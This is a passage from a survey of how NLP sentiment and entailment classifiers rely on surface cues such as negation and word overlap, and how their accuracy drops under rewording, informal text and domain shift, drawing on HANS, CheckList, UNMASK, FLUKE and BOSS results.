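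In the first two rows, "positive" and "neutral" both counted as correct. Systems usually handled a negation right next to the word it reverses, but mostly failed when the negation came at the end of the sentence or when a few neutral words separated the two. The services gave similar results in April 2020. The companies have had years to replace them, so the figures don't show how their current products perform.

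The second row also gives some information about confidence. BERT and RoBERTa had learned only two labels, so Ribeiro and colleagues counted any probability of "positive" between one third and two thirds as neutral. A failure in that row therefore means the model gave "negative" a probability of at least two thirds. That is a low threshold for a confident error, but it rules out near-ties. BERT reached it on 84.8% of the sentences and RoBERTa on 7.2%, although their accuracies on SST-2 were only about two points apart (92.7% and 94.8%).

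### Entailment without the premise

The simplest way to destroy the meaning in NLI is to delete the premise, since nobody can tell whether "The men are asleep" follows from a sentence they have not read. Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, trained a simple text classifier on hypotheses alone. It labelled 67.0% of the SNLI test set correctly, compared with 34.3% for a baseline that always chooses the most common label. On MultiNLI it scored 53.9% on the matched genres and 52.3% on the mismatched ones, compared with about 35% for the same baseline.

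The classifier was picking up the habits of the people who wrote the hypotheses. To contradict a caption, they used negations, wrote "sleeping", or mentioned a cat because many of the photos showed dogs. To write a neutral hypothesis, they added a reason or a purpose. To write an entailment, they made the premise vaguer with words like "animal" and "outdoors". Gururangan and colleagues point out that the example answer in SNLI's instructions contained both "animals" and "outdoors", which probably gave the workers the idea.

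Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018), in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, ran the same kind of test on ten datasets. On six of them, a model given only the hypothesis was more accurate than always guessing the most common label. The relative gains were largest on SNLI and MultiNLI, the two datasets for which people were asked to write a hypothesis for each label. On one dataset that a program had converted from another task, the hypothesis-only model scored 86.6%, while the best published result for models given both sentences was 80.6%.

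A hypothesis-only baseline proves that the cues are in the data, but a model that receives both sentences might still ignore them. Gururangan and colleagues tested this by splitting the SNLI test set according to whether a hypothesis-only classifier labeled each pair correctly. One of the best models of the time scored 93.4% on the pairs the classifier got right and 72.7% on the pairs it got wrong. This gap is consistent with the model relying on the cues, but the pairs the classifier got wrong may also be harder for other reasons.

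In a cleaner test, Kaushik and colleagues had workers rewrite SNLI premises so that the label changed while the hypothesis stayed the same, with one new premise for each of the two other labels. A hypothesis-only model gives the same answer to the original pair and both revisions, so it gets one revision right if it was wrong on the original and neither if it was right. A model that scores 69% on the originals should therefore score about 31% / 2 = 15.5% on the revisions, and theirs scored 15.4%. BERT, trained on all of SNLI with both premise and hypothesis, fell from 90.4% on the originals to 54.3% on the revisions. It was evidently using the premise, since it did far better than 15%, but the 36-point drop suggests that much of its success on SNLI had come from the hypothesis.

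### Three heuristics and a hundred BERTs

Word overlap is a cue that involves both sentences, so hypothesis-only tests cannot detect it. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, built a test set called HANS to find out whether NLI models rely on it. They considered three heuristics, each a narrower version of the one before:

- Lexical overlap: a premise entails any hypothesis made up of its words. This fails for "The doctor was paid by the actor" and "The doctor paid the actor".
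- Subsequence: a premise entails any unbroken string of its words. This fails for "The doctor near the actor danced" and "The actor danced".
- Constituent: a premise entails any complete grammatical unit within it. This fails for "If the artist slept, the actor ran" and "The artist slept".

All three work well on the source domain. In MultiNLI's training set, McCoy and colleagues counted 2,158 pairs for which lexical overlap gives the right answer and 261 for which it gives the wrong one. If a model used only the fact that every word of the hypothesis occurs in the premise, the right probability for "entailment" would therefore be 0.89. This corresponds to log-odds of 2.1, close to the invented weight of "good" in the walkout example. In HANS, which has 30,000 pairs from 30 templates, exactly half the pairs are entailments, so the right probability would be 0.5.

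BERT scored 84% on MultiNLI. On HANS, it was almost always right when the heuristic gave the correct label. When the heuristic gave the wrong label, BERT's accuracy averaged 16% for lexical overlap, 4% for subsequences and 16% for constituents, compared with 50% for guessing. It scored 0% on pairs like "The judge called the lawyer" and "The lawyer called the judge", where swapping the subject and object changes who did what.

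HANS is hard for people too. Crowd workers averaged 76%, although linguists reached 97%. But the workers made mistakes about equally often on both labels, while nearly all of BERT's mistakes came from answering "entailment". BERT could learn the distinction, but MultiNLI had too few examples that required it. When McCoy and colleagues added 30,000 HANS-like pairs to the training data, BERT did very well on HANS. Researchers still use HANS, including to measure the calibration of models in 2026.

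A model's score on HANS depends partly on chance, however. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, trained BERT on MultiNLI 100 times, changing only the order of the training examples and the starting weights of the small classifier on top. All 100 models scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on MultiNLI. The table gives the models' accuracy on the HANS pairs for which each heuristic is wrong.

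| Heuristic | Lowest | Mean | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | 5% | 28% | 55% |
| Subsequence | 1% | 5% | 14% |
| Constituent | 3% | 13% | 24% |

The models' accuracy on sentences with swapped subjects and objects ranged from 0% to 66%. A developer who picked one by its MultiNLI score could not have known where in that range it would fall. Even the best models barely beat chance on lexical overlap, and none came close to chance on the other two heuristics.

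### Are such items too artificial to matter?

If difficult cases are rare, a shortcut that fails on them causes few errors and might not seem worth worrying about. Few passengers would write that, given it's a Tuesday, they wouldn't call the pilot great. The 261 pairs that contradict the overlap heuristic make up less than 0.1% of MultiNLI's training set. The BERT and RoBERTa models that failed CheckList's negation tests were right on 91.5% and 93.9%, respectively, of the SST-2 validation sentences that contain a negation.

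BERT's 84.8% failure rate on one template does not estimate its error rate on real reviews. The effect shrinks as the items get closer to ordinary text. BERT lost roughly five points on the crowd workers' revisions and ten on the experts' edits.

These experiments are meant to isolate a cause, which ordinary test sets do poorly. A real review containing "not" usually has other words that reveal its sentiment, so a correct label does not show that the model handled the negation. A template removes those other words. Negation is also fairly common, appearing in 18% of SST-2's validation sentences, and the share can be higher in other domains. Microsoft's sentiment team already had benchmarks for negation, but it found many previously unknown bugs in a five-hour session with CheckList and planned to fix them.

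There is also some evidence about confident errors from ordinary sentence pairs, which were not designed to mislead a model. In *Learning from Others' Mistakes*, Sanh, Wolf and colleagues (2020) trained a very small relative of BERT on MultiNLI and sorted by hand 1,000 training pairs that it got wrong with high certainty. In 43% of them, the model predicted "contradiction" and the hypothesis contained a negation word. In another 43%, it predicted "entailment" and the two sentences shared at least five words. So in 86% of these confident errors, the prediction matched the label that a known cue suggests.

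The 86% comes from a model with 4 million weights and an accuracy of 67%, against 110 million and 84% for the standard BERT. Sanh and colleagues chose it because weak models rely on cues. They do not report how common the same cues are among its correct answers, so we cannot tell from the 86% how much a cue raises the risk of a confident error.

### Newer language models without the nouns

*Shortcuts or Memorisation?* (Talman and Chatzikyriakidis, 2026) tested eight language models and fine-tuned encoders by deleting whole classes of words. Deleting the nouns turns the pair "A soccer game with multiple males playing" and "Some men are playing a sport" into "A with multiple playing" and "Some are playing a". A reader can hardly judge whether the first sentence entails the second, but a "not" or "never" in the hypothesis would remain.

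They measured how much of its above-chance performance each system kept:

R = 100 × (s_pert − c) / (s_clean − c),

where s_clean is the score on intact text, s_pert the score on the altered text, and c the score from guessing, which is 1/3 for three labels. A model that drops from 90% to 70% has an R of about 65.

Damaged input also biases language models towards a single answer. Muse Glimmer 30B gave the same answer to at least 96% of the items without nouns on MultiNLI and on the first round of ANLI. Plain accuracy then understates how well the model can still tell items apart. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis therefore used centred accuracy where they had a language model's scores for each answer. They subtracted each answer's average score over all items, then picked the answer with the highest result. This correction can also serve as a remedy for the bias. For DeepSeek-V4-Pro, it raised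 R on MultiNLI from 22 to 49.

| System | R on MultiNLI, no nouns | R on ANLI, no nouns |
|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa (fine-tuned) | 72 | 24 |
| OLMo 3 32B | 70 | 19 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 68 | 14 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 63 | 29 |
| GPT-4o | 56 | 26 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 49 | 25 |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | 47 | 25 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 36 | 23 |
| Grok 4.7 (reasons before answering) | 43 | 38 |

Every system that answers directly kept 36–72% of its performance on MultiNLI but only 14–29% on ANLI, a dataset of hypotheses that had fooled a strong model. Size made little difference, as the two OLMo models show. The models kept most of their performance on SST-2, which is less surprising because deleting nouns leaves sentiment words like "good" and "awful" in place.

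MultiNLI is old and widely copied, so the models might have memorized it. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis searched a public training corpus closely related to OLMo 3's and found little sign of memorization. Scores fell about as much on pairs whose premises appear in the corpus as on the others. Across 80 comparisons, the average difference was 0.8 points, and the few clear differences went in both directions.

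Their best evidence comes from 368 new pairs, with premises from Wikipedia text written after 1 September 2026. Two language models that were not being tested wrote most of the hypotheses, either in MultiNLI's style or under instructions to avoid the best-known cues. Volunteers checked the labels, which left 168 pairs in MultiNLI's style, 148 cue-free pairs, and 52 pairs of old and revised Wikipedia sentences. When nouns were removed, all eight language models kept more on the MultiNLI-style pairs (50–75%) than on the cue-free ones (37–57%). When only nouns and verbs remained, which removed "not" and "never", all seven models tested kept less on the MultiNLI-style pairs (42–59%) than on the cue-free ones (62–74%).

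No model could have memorized these pairs, so the cues are the more likely explanation. The comparison is imperfect because most pairs had a single annotator, none of the annotators was a native English speaker, and the cue-free hypotheses were longer. With the text intact, the models scored 93–98% on the cue-free pairs, so they can draw the inference without an obvious cue. Deleting words shows that cues are enough for many correct answers on MultiNLI. Unlike HANS, it does not test cues that conflict with the meaning, so it does not show how often a newer model would follow the cue in those cases.

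High retention is not always a sign of shortcuts either. On yes/no questions from BioASQ, a biomedical benchmark, five of the models kept 64–89% of their above-chance performance when the evidence passages were removed. A classifier that used only the wording of the questions did no better than always giving the most common answer, so the models were probably using medical information learned in training.

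Grok 4.7 is the one exception to the gap between MultiNLI and ANLI, and the only system in the test that reasons before it answers. The evidence that reasoning explains the exception is weak, because the result comes from one model on the first 400 items of each task, and its MultiNLI figure has a sampling error of roughly 12 points either way. Grok also returns no answer scores, so its figures are plain accuracies, and centring might have raised the MultiNLI one as it did for DeepSeek. Mistral Large 3, the only other language model without centred scores, has the next smallest gap. On the new pairs, Grok's results were like those of the other systems, keeping 50% without nouns in MultiNLI's style and 42% on the cue-free pairs.

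## Experiments that keep the meaning and change the wording

Another viewer might have written the walkout sentence as "Trailer was solid and the cast is great, still bailed after an hour." The wording is different, but the verdict is the same, so the correct label is still "negative". Text from a new source often differs in this way, which is a covariate shift. Researchers can create this shift by rewording test items, then compare a model's answers on the two versions. Since both versions have the same correct label, any lost accuracy measures how much the model depends on the wording.

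That reasoning fails if the edit changes the meaning as well, and edits often do.

### Checking that the meaning survives

Aliyu, Chibuike and colleagues (2025), in *When Distributions Shifts*, told GPT-4o-mini to paraphrase tweets in two Nigerian languages, keeping the sentiment but changing the wording. The accuracy of a simple classifier trained on the original tweets fell from 67.9% to 66.0% on the Yoruba paraphrases and from 75.9% to 64.3% on the Igbo ones.

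A classifier trained on the Igbo paraphrases themselves still reached only 68.3% on paraphrases, so unfamiliar wording explains only about 4 of the 11.6 points lost in Igbo. Most of the rest probably comes from paraphrases that express the sentiment less clearly. Aliyu and colleagues report that the Igbo paraphrases drifted further from the originals, and that GPT-4o-mini had trouble with proverbs and sarcasm.

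An automatic label cannot show whether rewording preserved a text's meaning. *From Notepad AI to Social Media* (2026) reports that rewriting toxic comments in four styles, such as formal and humorous, often changed their emotion label. A RoBERTa model assigned at least some of those labels, so either the rewriting changed the emotion or the new wording caused the classifier to make an error.

Arakelyan, Liu and Augenstein (2024), in *Semantic Sensitivities and Inconsistent Predictions*, kept a reworded sentence only if the NLI model under test predicted that the old and new sentences entailed each other. Performance still fell by an average of 12.92% in the source domain and 23.71% outside it. The models were giving different labels to sentences they had classified as equivalent. But Arakelyan and colleagues searched for edits that would change the label, so ordinary rewording should reduce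 performance less.

For comparison, *LLMs Show Surface-Form Brittleness Under Paraphrase Stress Tests* (2025) reports that two small language models scored 6 to 10 points lower on reworded science questions.

### Slang, emoji and filler words

Aluguvelly (2026), in *When Informal Text Breaks NLI*, made SNLI and MultiNLI pairs look like text messages in three ways:

- Slang replaced formal words, for example "homie" for "friend" and "gonna" for "going to".
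- Emoji replaced common nouns and verbs, about three per SNLI pair.
- One of nine filler expressions, such as "no cap", "deadass" or "tbh", went at the end of the hypothesis.

Aluguvelly fine-tuned two encoders, ELECTRA-small (14 million weights) and RoBERTa-large (355 million), on the unaltered training sets. Slang lowered their accuracy by at most 1.1 points. The table gives accuracy for the other edits. Where there are two figures, the second is the accuracy when a program converted the text back to formal English before the frozen model classified it.

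| Model and dataset | Original text | Emoji | Filler | All three edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ELECTRA, SNLI | 89.07% | 80.93 → 88.71% | 80.19 → 82.36% | 75.88 → 84.43% |
| ELECTRA, MultiNLI | 81.51% | 80.97 → 81.50% | 75.54 → 77.09% | 76.11 → 78.73% |
| RoBERTa, SNLI | 93.12% | 85.12 → 92.70% | 89.77 → 90.63% | 82.14 → 91.02% |
| RoBERTa, MultiNLI | 90.55% | 89.80 → 90.31% | 87.57 → 87.78% | 87.99 → 88.97% |

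Before text reaches ELECTRA's network, a tokenizer splits it into pieces from a fixed vocabulary. That vocabulary has no emoji, so the tokenizer replaces each one with the same placeholder for unknown characters, and the emoji for a man and a dog become identical. In SNLI, 93.6% of the pairs with emoji contained at least one placeholder, and the average was 2.9 per pair.

Emoji also blur some distinctions, because "man", "boy" and "guy" can all become the same picture. The conversion results show that the emoji text still contained nearly everything needed for the right answer. The conversion program received only that text and always turned that shared picture into "man", yet ELECTRA scored 88.71% on its output.

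Filler words cause a different problem, because ELECTRA's vocabulary covers them but they never appear in the NLI training data. The model treats them as if they affected the inference. The premise "two young boys of opposing teams play football, wearing protection uniforms" entails "boys play football". Adding "deadass" at the end does not change that, but ELECTRA labelled the altered version as a contradiction.

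Emoji and fillers push ELECTRA's errors in opposite directions. With emoji, it correctly labelled only 78% of the true contradictions in SNLI and split the rest about evenly between neutral and entailment. With fillers, it correctly labelled 93% of them but also labelled 14% of the entailments and 17% of the neutral pairs as contradictions. If the three labels are equally common, it predicted "contradiction" for about 30% of the pairs with emoji and 41% of those with fillers.

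One possible reason is that "no cap" contains "no", and negation words are a known cue for contradiction. Aluguvelly does not break the errors down by filler, so this is a guess. The results include only the labels, not their probabilities, so they don't show how many of these errors were confident.

RoBERTa, the larger model, lost 3.4 points on SNLI when fillers were added, while ELECTRA lost 8.9. Aluguvelly suggests that this is because RoBERTa had been trained on more informal text before fine-tuning. With emoji, RoBERTa lost 8.0 points and ELECTRA 8.1. RoBERTa's tokenizer can encode any character, but it splits an emoji into several pieces that apparently gave the model little information. GPT-4o-mini, prompted without examples, lost 4.9 points on emoji and 1.6 on fillers. The three models differ in tokenizer and training text as well as size, so the comparison can't isolate the effect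 of size.

Replacing words with emoji lowered both encoders' scores on MultiNLI by less than a point. The replaced words are everyday nouns and verbs, which are probably much rarer in MultiNLI than in photo captions.

### What conversion fixed, and an unexplained result

Conversion removed nearly all the damage from emoji without changing the models. It did much less for fillers, which is odd because Aluguvelly reports that the program found and removed every filler. That should have restored the original hypothesis and an accuracy of about 89% for ELECTRA on SNLI, but the actual figure was 82.36%. The other three rows of the table show similar shortfalls.

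Aluguvelly says the result is weak because a fixed list misses new expressions, but every filler in this test was on the list. The removal may have left some trace in the text, or the code may have a fault. Until someone finds the cause, the 82.36% result is poor evidence that removing fillers does not work.

Aluguvelly also retrained the models on a mixture of formal and informal text. This raised ELECTRA to 89.44% on fillers but only to 84.67% on emoji, as one would expect if the tokenizer had already discarded the information. RoBERTa's tokenizer keeps the emoji in pieces, and the model did about as well with retraining (92.74%) as with conversion (92.70%), so it could learn what the pieces meant.

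These conditions favour conversion, because the program reversed edits that its own designer had made. People use emoji more freely than a word list can capture, and slang changes quickly. Rewriting inputs with a language model, covered later, does not depend on a list. The losses are also probably larger than they would be in practice, because Aluguvelly applied the edits wherever possible.

### Removing one cue at a time

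Informal text changes many words at once. To find out which cues a model relies on, Ravuru and Srivastava (2026), in *UNMASK*, removed specific cues while keeping the label. Their procedure has five steps:

1. GPT-4o reads batches of training examples without their labels and proposes surface patterns. It writes each as a line of code that returns true or false for any example. One rule checks whether the hypothesis contains "no", "not", "never" or a similar word.
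2. The rules run on 5,000 training examples. A rule survives if it is significantly associated with a label in two separate parts of the data. For MultiNLI, this step and the removal of near-duplicates reduced 625 proposals to 10.
3. A screening step looks at examples that contain the cue but have a different label, and checks whether the model predicts the cue's label unusually often.
4. GPT-4o rewrites examples to remove the cue and keep the label. The code confirms that the cue is gone. A second language model, Qwen3-32B, labels the edited example without seeing the intended answer, and a mismatch sends the edit back.
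5. For each pair of versions, the change in the probability of the cue's label y is

Δp = p(y | edited text) − p(y | original text).

Ravuru and Srivastava count a cue as used if the probability falls by more than 3 percentage points on average and the fall is statistically significant. They trained BERT and RoBERTa on MultiNLI three times each. BERT used the same nine of the ten cues in every run, and RoBERTa used the same six. The table shows six of the ten cues tested. An odds ratio of 3 means the odds of the label are three times as high when the cue is present.

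| Cue | Label | Odds ratio | Average Δp (points) | Used by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The sentences share more than two words | Entailment | 3.49 | −15.0 | Both |
| The hypothesis is over 1.5 times as long as the premise | Neutral | 3.26 | −11.1 | Both |
| The hypothesis contains a negation | Contradiction | 2.86 | −7.9 | Both |
| "There", "was", "is" or "are" in the premise, "no" or "none" in the hypothesis | Contradiction | 5.39 | −6.8 | BERT |
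| "And", "but" or "however" in the premise, "never" or "always" in the hypothesis | Contradiction | 3.35 | −6.7 | BERT |
| "Always", "all" or "every" in the premise, "never", "none" or "no" in the hypothesis | Contradiction | 10.01 | −7.4 | Neither |

The cue in the last row is the one most strongly linked to a label in the data, but it failed the significance test. Ravuru and Srivastava take this to mean that the model did not learn to use the cue despite the strong correlation. However, the test had only 27 edited pairs, and the cue's average change was larger than that of two cues that passed, so BERT may well use all ten cues.

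The edits did not always keep the meaning. A human reviewer found that 45 of 50 NLI edits clearly preserved the label and the other five were borderline, such as one that changed "never" to "rarely". If one edit in ten turned a contradiction into a neutral pair, the average probability of "contradiction" would fall by up to ten percentage points even for a perfect model, which is as large as several of the measured effects. But such label changes can't explain the cues that only BERT used, because RoBERTa received the same edits and its probabilities hardly changed.

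In the theory section's terms, word overlap is an insufficient cue, not an irrelevant one, and an entailment with few shared words can be harder to recognize. Part of the 15-point fall may reflect that difficulty. A model that depends on overlap also isn't always misled by it. Ravuru and Srivastava's RoBERTa and BERT models had both used the overlap cues, but on the HANS pairs where lexical overlap suggests the wrong answer, the RoBERTa models were right 80.5% of the time and the BERT models 9.5%.

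They also tested whether NLI shortcuts affect an entailment model when it classifies sentiment. Retraining BERT to rely less on these shortcuts raised its accuracy on all of HANS from 52.4% to 65.0%, but raised its accuracy on SST-2 only from 81.2% to 81.4%. This weakens the earlier suspicion that word overlap also misleads entailment models on sentiment. A hypothesis about a review's sentiment may share too few words with the review for overlap to matter.

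### Why BERT seemed not to use sentiment words

Ravuru and Srivastava repeated the procedure with BERT trained on sentiment, where each cue was a short list of words such as "superb", "excellent" and "wonderful". They had enough examples to test five cues on SST-2 and eight on IMDB, and BERT used none of them. Removing a cue changed the probability of its label by an average of 0.26 points on SST-2 and 0.67 on IMDB. They had expected this because people use such words to express sentiment, so the correlations are not an accident of data collection. They describe the models as having "learned to ignore" these correlations.

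The result covers only one training run of one architecture, on text from the source domain. The edited reviews had to remain clearly positive or negative, so reviews that lost the word "excellent" still contained other praise. When a review contains several pieces of evidence for the same label, removing one can leave the model's answer almost unchanged.

Measuring the effect in probabilities hides it further. Suppose BERT assigns a glowing review log-odds of 7 for "positive", or a probability of 0.999. Removing a word worth 2.0, the invented weight of "good" in the earlier example, lowers the log-odds to 5 and the probability to 0.993. That is a fall of 0.6 percentage points, close to the IMDB average and well below the 3-point threshold. In the walkout sentence, where the other words add up to −0.3, adding the same 2.0 changes the label to "positive" with a confidence of 0.85. Ravuru and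 Srivastava don't report the starting probabilities, so it's unclear how often this happened, but a test that uses probabilities near 1 could easily miss a strong cue.

Two of their other results suggest that BERT does use these words. First, all eight IMDB cues had passed the screening step, so BERT predicted "positive" unusually often for negative reviews that contained words like "excellent", and "negative" unusually often for positive reviews that contained negative words. This is close to the problem of "good" in a negative sentence, but it is only a correlation, since negative reviews that contain "excellent" may be more mixed in general. Second, when they erased the directions linked to the eight cues from BERT's internal representation, its accuracy on IMDB fell from 92.1% to 72.2%, whereas a model that ignored those words should have lost little accuracy.

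A direct test of how praise affects the classification of a negative review would add praise to the review and keep its overall verdict negative. Removing praise from a positive review can't show this effect.

### Which rewordings affect sentiment

*FLUKE* (Otmakhova, Truong and colleagues, 2025) included something close to that test among 17 types of small edit to SST-2 sentences. GPT-4o made the edits, and paid annotators checked whether each edit followed the instructions and read fluently. The annotators rejected about a quarter of the word replacements and half of the edits that swapped a simple word for one with a prefix or suffix, so unchecked rewording is risky.

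The researchers tested fine-tuned BERT, GPT-2 and T5 models and five prompted language models, the newest being GPT-5. The score is the percentage of edited sentences on which a model's result changed. The score includes answers that went from wrong to right as well as from right to wrong, so accuracy can fall by less than the score.

| Edit | BERT | GPT-5 | Average of eight models |
|---|---|---|---|
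| Spelling mistake | 4.0 | 0.0 | 2.1 |
| Synonym, idiom or related word | 6.0 | 1.0 | 4.1 |
| Casual style | 9.0 | 3.0 | 5.5 |
| Singlish, the English-based creole of Singapore | 9.8 | 2.9 | 6.5 |
| Active to passive voice | 9.0 | 5.0 | 6.8 |
| Extra sentiment word or phrase | 19.0 | 11.0 | 14.1 |
| Negation | 22.9 | 16.7 | 19.1 |

The first five edits should not change the correct label, and on average they changed the result for only about 2–7% of sentences. Each type of edit has about 100 sentences, so small differences between rows mean little. For example, BERT's 9.0% for casual style has a confidence interval from 4.8% to 16.2%. GPT-5's results changed less often than BERT's on all five edits.

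Negation belongs in a separate group because annotators found that it changed the correct label in 53% of cases. A model can fail by keeping its answer when the correct label has changed, or by changing its answer when the label has not. The 19.1 figure combines both kinds of error, so it does not measure dependence on wording alone.

Adding a sentiment word is the edit closest to putting "good" in a negative sentence. Otmakhova and colleagues conclude that such additions easily mislead models when a sentence already expresses some sentiment. BERT's output changed on 19.0% of these sentences, which is indirect evidence that it does not ignore sentiment words. That figure combines additions that conflict with the sentence's overall sentiment and additions that reinforce it. The researchers report new sentiment labels only for negation, so some additions may have changed the overall sentiment.

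They also told GPT-5 in the prompt what kind of edit had been made to each text. This did not help on sentiment, where the share of changed results rose by an average of 0.2 points.

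## Tests on real text from another domain

Testing a film-review classifier on real tweets gives a more realistic error rate than testing it on edited reviews, but the cause of the errors is harder to identify because tweets differ from reviews in many ways. The result also depends heavily on the choice of target domain, with published accuracy losses ranging from zero to more than 40 percentage points. Nearly all of these tests measure only accuracy. The next section covers how confident models are when they make such errors.

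### Early results

In *Thumbs up?* (2002), Pang, Lee and Vaithyanathan tested whether standard methods for sorting texts by topic could also sort film reviews by sentiment. They first asked two graduate students to list words that signal praise or blame. Counting the words on each list gave the right label for 58% and 64% of 1,400 reviews, where guessing gives 50%. A list chosen with the help of word counts reached 69% and included "still" and the question mark, which few people would have thought of. The best classifier, an SVM that learned its own word weights, reached 82.9%. It scored only 72.8% when it used the number of times each word occurred, which fits the earlier point about counting "good" twice.

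Pang and colleagues looked for reasons why sentiment was harder to classify than topic and noticed a pattern they called "thwarted expectations". One reviewer writes that a film "should be brilliant", praises the plot and the cast, and concludes that it "can't hold up". The walkout sentence has the same structure. The pattern also occurs in reverse, as when a reviewer calls a film "a really awful movie" and then admits to loving it. Pang and colleagues described the pattern as common, but they did not measure how often it occurred or misled their classifiers. They expected it in other opinionated writing too, such as editorials.

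Sentiment classifiers also make more errors when the type of product under review changes. Blitzer, Foster and Kakade (2011) give "packed with fascinating info" and "plot is very predictable" as typical praise and criticism of books, but neither phrase helps much in classifying reviews of blenders. Labelling reviews for every product is impractical, so Blitzer, Dredze and Pereira (2007), in *Biographies, Bollywood, Boom-boxes and Blenders*, used unlabelled reviews from the original and new domains to work out which words play similar roles. On average, this removed 46% of the extra error that a change of product caused in an ordinary classifier.

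Word lists written by people have the same problem. In *When Is a Liability Not a Liability?* (2011), Tim Loughran and Bill McDonald applied a general-purpose list of negative words from Harvard to the annual reports of US companies. Almost three quarters of the matches were words such as "tax", "cost" and "liability", which are not usually negative in finance.

### Choosing a difficult target

For years, researchers mostly tested sentiment models on whichever datasets were popular. *Revisiting Out-of-distribution Robustness in NLP* (Yuan, Chen and colleagues, 2023) criticizes several benchmarks for this, including GLUE-X, which adds test sets from other sources to the GLUE tasks. Researchers often trained on SST and tested on IMDB, or the reverse, although both consist of film reviews.

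Yuan and colleagues built a benchmark called BOSS, using three rules:

- The source dataset must be large and varied.
- The targets must come from different kinds of text and have little in common with the source data. To measure this, a language model converts each text into a vector, and the similarity of two datasets is the cosine of the angle between their average vectors, multiplied by 100.
- Among the remaining candidates, the researchers prefer the dataset on which a model trained on the source loses the most accuracy.

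For sentiment, the source is a set of Amazon reviews from 29 product categories. The table shows how a T5 model trained on them performed on all seven candidate datasets. Yuan and colleagues chose the last three as targets.

| Test set | Text | Labels | Average length (words) | Similarity to Amazon | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Product reviews | 3 | 55 | 100 | 90.9% |
| DSC | Product reviews | 2 | 130 | 86 | 95.6% |
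| IMDB | Film reviews | 2 | 229 | 37 | 92.7% |
| Yelp | Reviews of local businesses | 3 | 132 | 49 | 89.3% |
| SST | Sentences from film reviews | 3 | 19 | 34 | 75.2% |
| SemEval | Tweets | 3 | 20 | 25 | 49.9% |
| DynaSent | Difficult sentences, some written to fool a model | 3 | 14 | 57 | 47.4% |

Because of the third rule, the losses on the chosen targets are close to the worst that Yuan and colleagues could find. They help tell strong models from weak ones, but they do not estimate the loss in a typical new domain.

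The table also shows that a change of subject explains little of the difference in accuracy. By the similarity measure, DynaSent is closer to Amazon than Yelp or IMDB is, yet the model did worst on DynaSent. DynaSent and Yelp are very similar, with a score of 89, but the model's accuracy on them differs by 42 points. For IMDB and SST, which have a score of 85, accuracy differs by 18 points.

Text length fits the results better. The model scored at least 89% on every full-review dataset and at most 75% on every short-text dataset. One misleading word can decide the label of a 14-word sentence but rarely that of a long review. However, the short-text datasets differ from the full reviews in other ways too. For example, people selected or wrote DynaSent's sentences to be difficult.

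The neutral label may matter even more. DSC and IMDB have no neutral texts, which makes them easier. Yelp has them, but its labels probably come from star ratings, as Amazon's do, so "neutral" means a middling score in both. People labelled the tweets by reading them, and a tweet can be neutral because it expresses no opinion. Some of the 41 points lost on tweets may therefore come from a change in what the label means, which better language understanding would not fix.

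In the entailment tests, the T5 model scored 89.4% on the source dataset, MultiNLI. It scored 63.3% on WANLI, whose pairs GPT-3 generated to imitate difficult patterns in MultiNLI. It scored 37.1% on ContractNLI, whose premises are whole contracts, and 36.2% on ANLI. Guessing among three equally common labels would score 33%.

### Does a better source score help?

Yuan and colleagues also asked whether a model that improves on the source improves on the target too. They varied the size of the model, the length of training, the number of training examples and the share of weights that training could change, and plotted accuracy on the target against accuracy on the source. Three patterns emerged:

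- On all the sentiment pairs, target accuracy rose in a straight line with source accuracy, but more slowly. Better models did better on both, and the gap between the two widened.
- In question answering, target scores hardly moved at first and then rose quickly once the source score passed a certain point.
- On NLI pairs, the usual pattern was a V. As models improved on the source, they first got worse on the target and later recovered.

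Yuan and colleagues suggest that the V comes from a competing, easier task, such as detecting word overlap. On their account, a middling model learns this shortcut and follows it even where it fails, while a stronger model learns enough of the real task to ignore it. The explanation fits the HANS results, but Yuan and colleagues did not test it by measuring what the models relied on. On ANLI, accuracy stays between about 28% and 38% across the whole V, so even the models whose accuracy recovered were barely better than guessing.

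They also tried five training methods that are meant to make models more robust. None gave a consistent improvement over ordinary fine-tuning.

### Prompted language models on the same targets

Large language models did worse than the fine-tuned T5 on both source datasets but better on most of the target datasets. The table gives accuracy for two OpenAI models, prompted without solved examples.

| Test set | T5 (fine-tuned) | text-davinci-003 | gpt-3.5-turbo |
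|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon (source) | 90.9% | 82.9% | 85.6% |
| DynaSent | 47.4% | 70.1% | 74.5% |
| SemEval | 49.9% | 66.9% | 68.3% |
| SST | 75.2% | 77.1% | 77.0% |
| MultiNLI (source) | 89.4% | 69.7% | 68.8% |
| ANLI | 36.2% | 48.4% | 46.8% |
| ContractNLI | 37.1% | 37.4% | 50.8% |
| WANLI | 63.3% | 52.2% | 49.0% |

These models date from 2022 and 2023, so the absolute figures are out of date, but the comparison is still useful because the language models were not fine-tuned on the Amazon reviews. gpt-3.5-turbo scored 9 to 17 points lower on the sentiment targets than on Amazon, probably because the targets are harder or their labels less clear. T5, which was fine-tuned on Amazon, lost 16 to 44 points on the same targets. Subtracting gpt-3.5-turbo's loss from T5's suggests that fine-tuning accounts for about 7 points of T5's loss on SST, 24 on SemEval and 32 on DynaSent.

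That is only a rough estimate. Yuan and colleagues warn that the language models may have seen the test sets during training, which would raise their scores on the targets. DynaSent also used fine-tuned classifiers to find difficult sentences, which puts a model like T5 at a disadvantage.

### Why other researchers find almost no loss

In *Whispers of Doubt Amidst Echoes of Triumph in NLP Robustness*, Gupta, Rajendhran and colleagues (2023) reached a much more optimistic conclusion about sentiment. They collected the pairs of training and test sets used to study robustness in 177 papers from 2020 to 2022. They then fine-tuned 19 models, with 60 million to 13 billion weights, and tested them on these pairs. On 14 of the pairs, at least one model scored above 90% on the source and lost no more than 3 points on the target. Gupta and colleagues argue that researchers can no longer learn much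 from such pairs.

| Training set | Test set | Source accuracy | Target accuracy | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | Amazon | 92.4% | 94.9% | +2.5 |
| IMDB | Yelp | 89.1% | 91.0% | +1.9 |
| SST-2 | IMDB | 96.0% | 95.3% | −0.7 |
| Yelp | IMDB | 98.6% | 94.8% | −3.8 |
| IMDB | Tweets | 89.1% | 81.3% | −7.8 |
| MultiNLI | SNLI | 91.5% | 90.2% | −1.3 |
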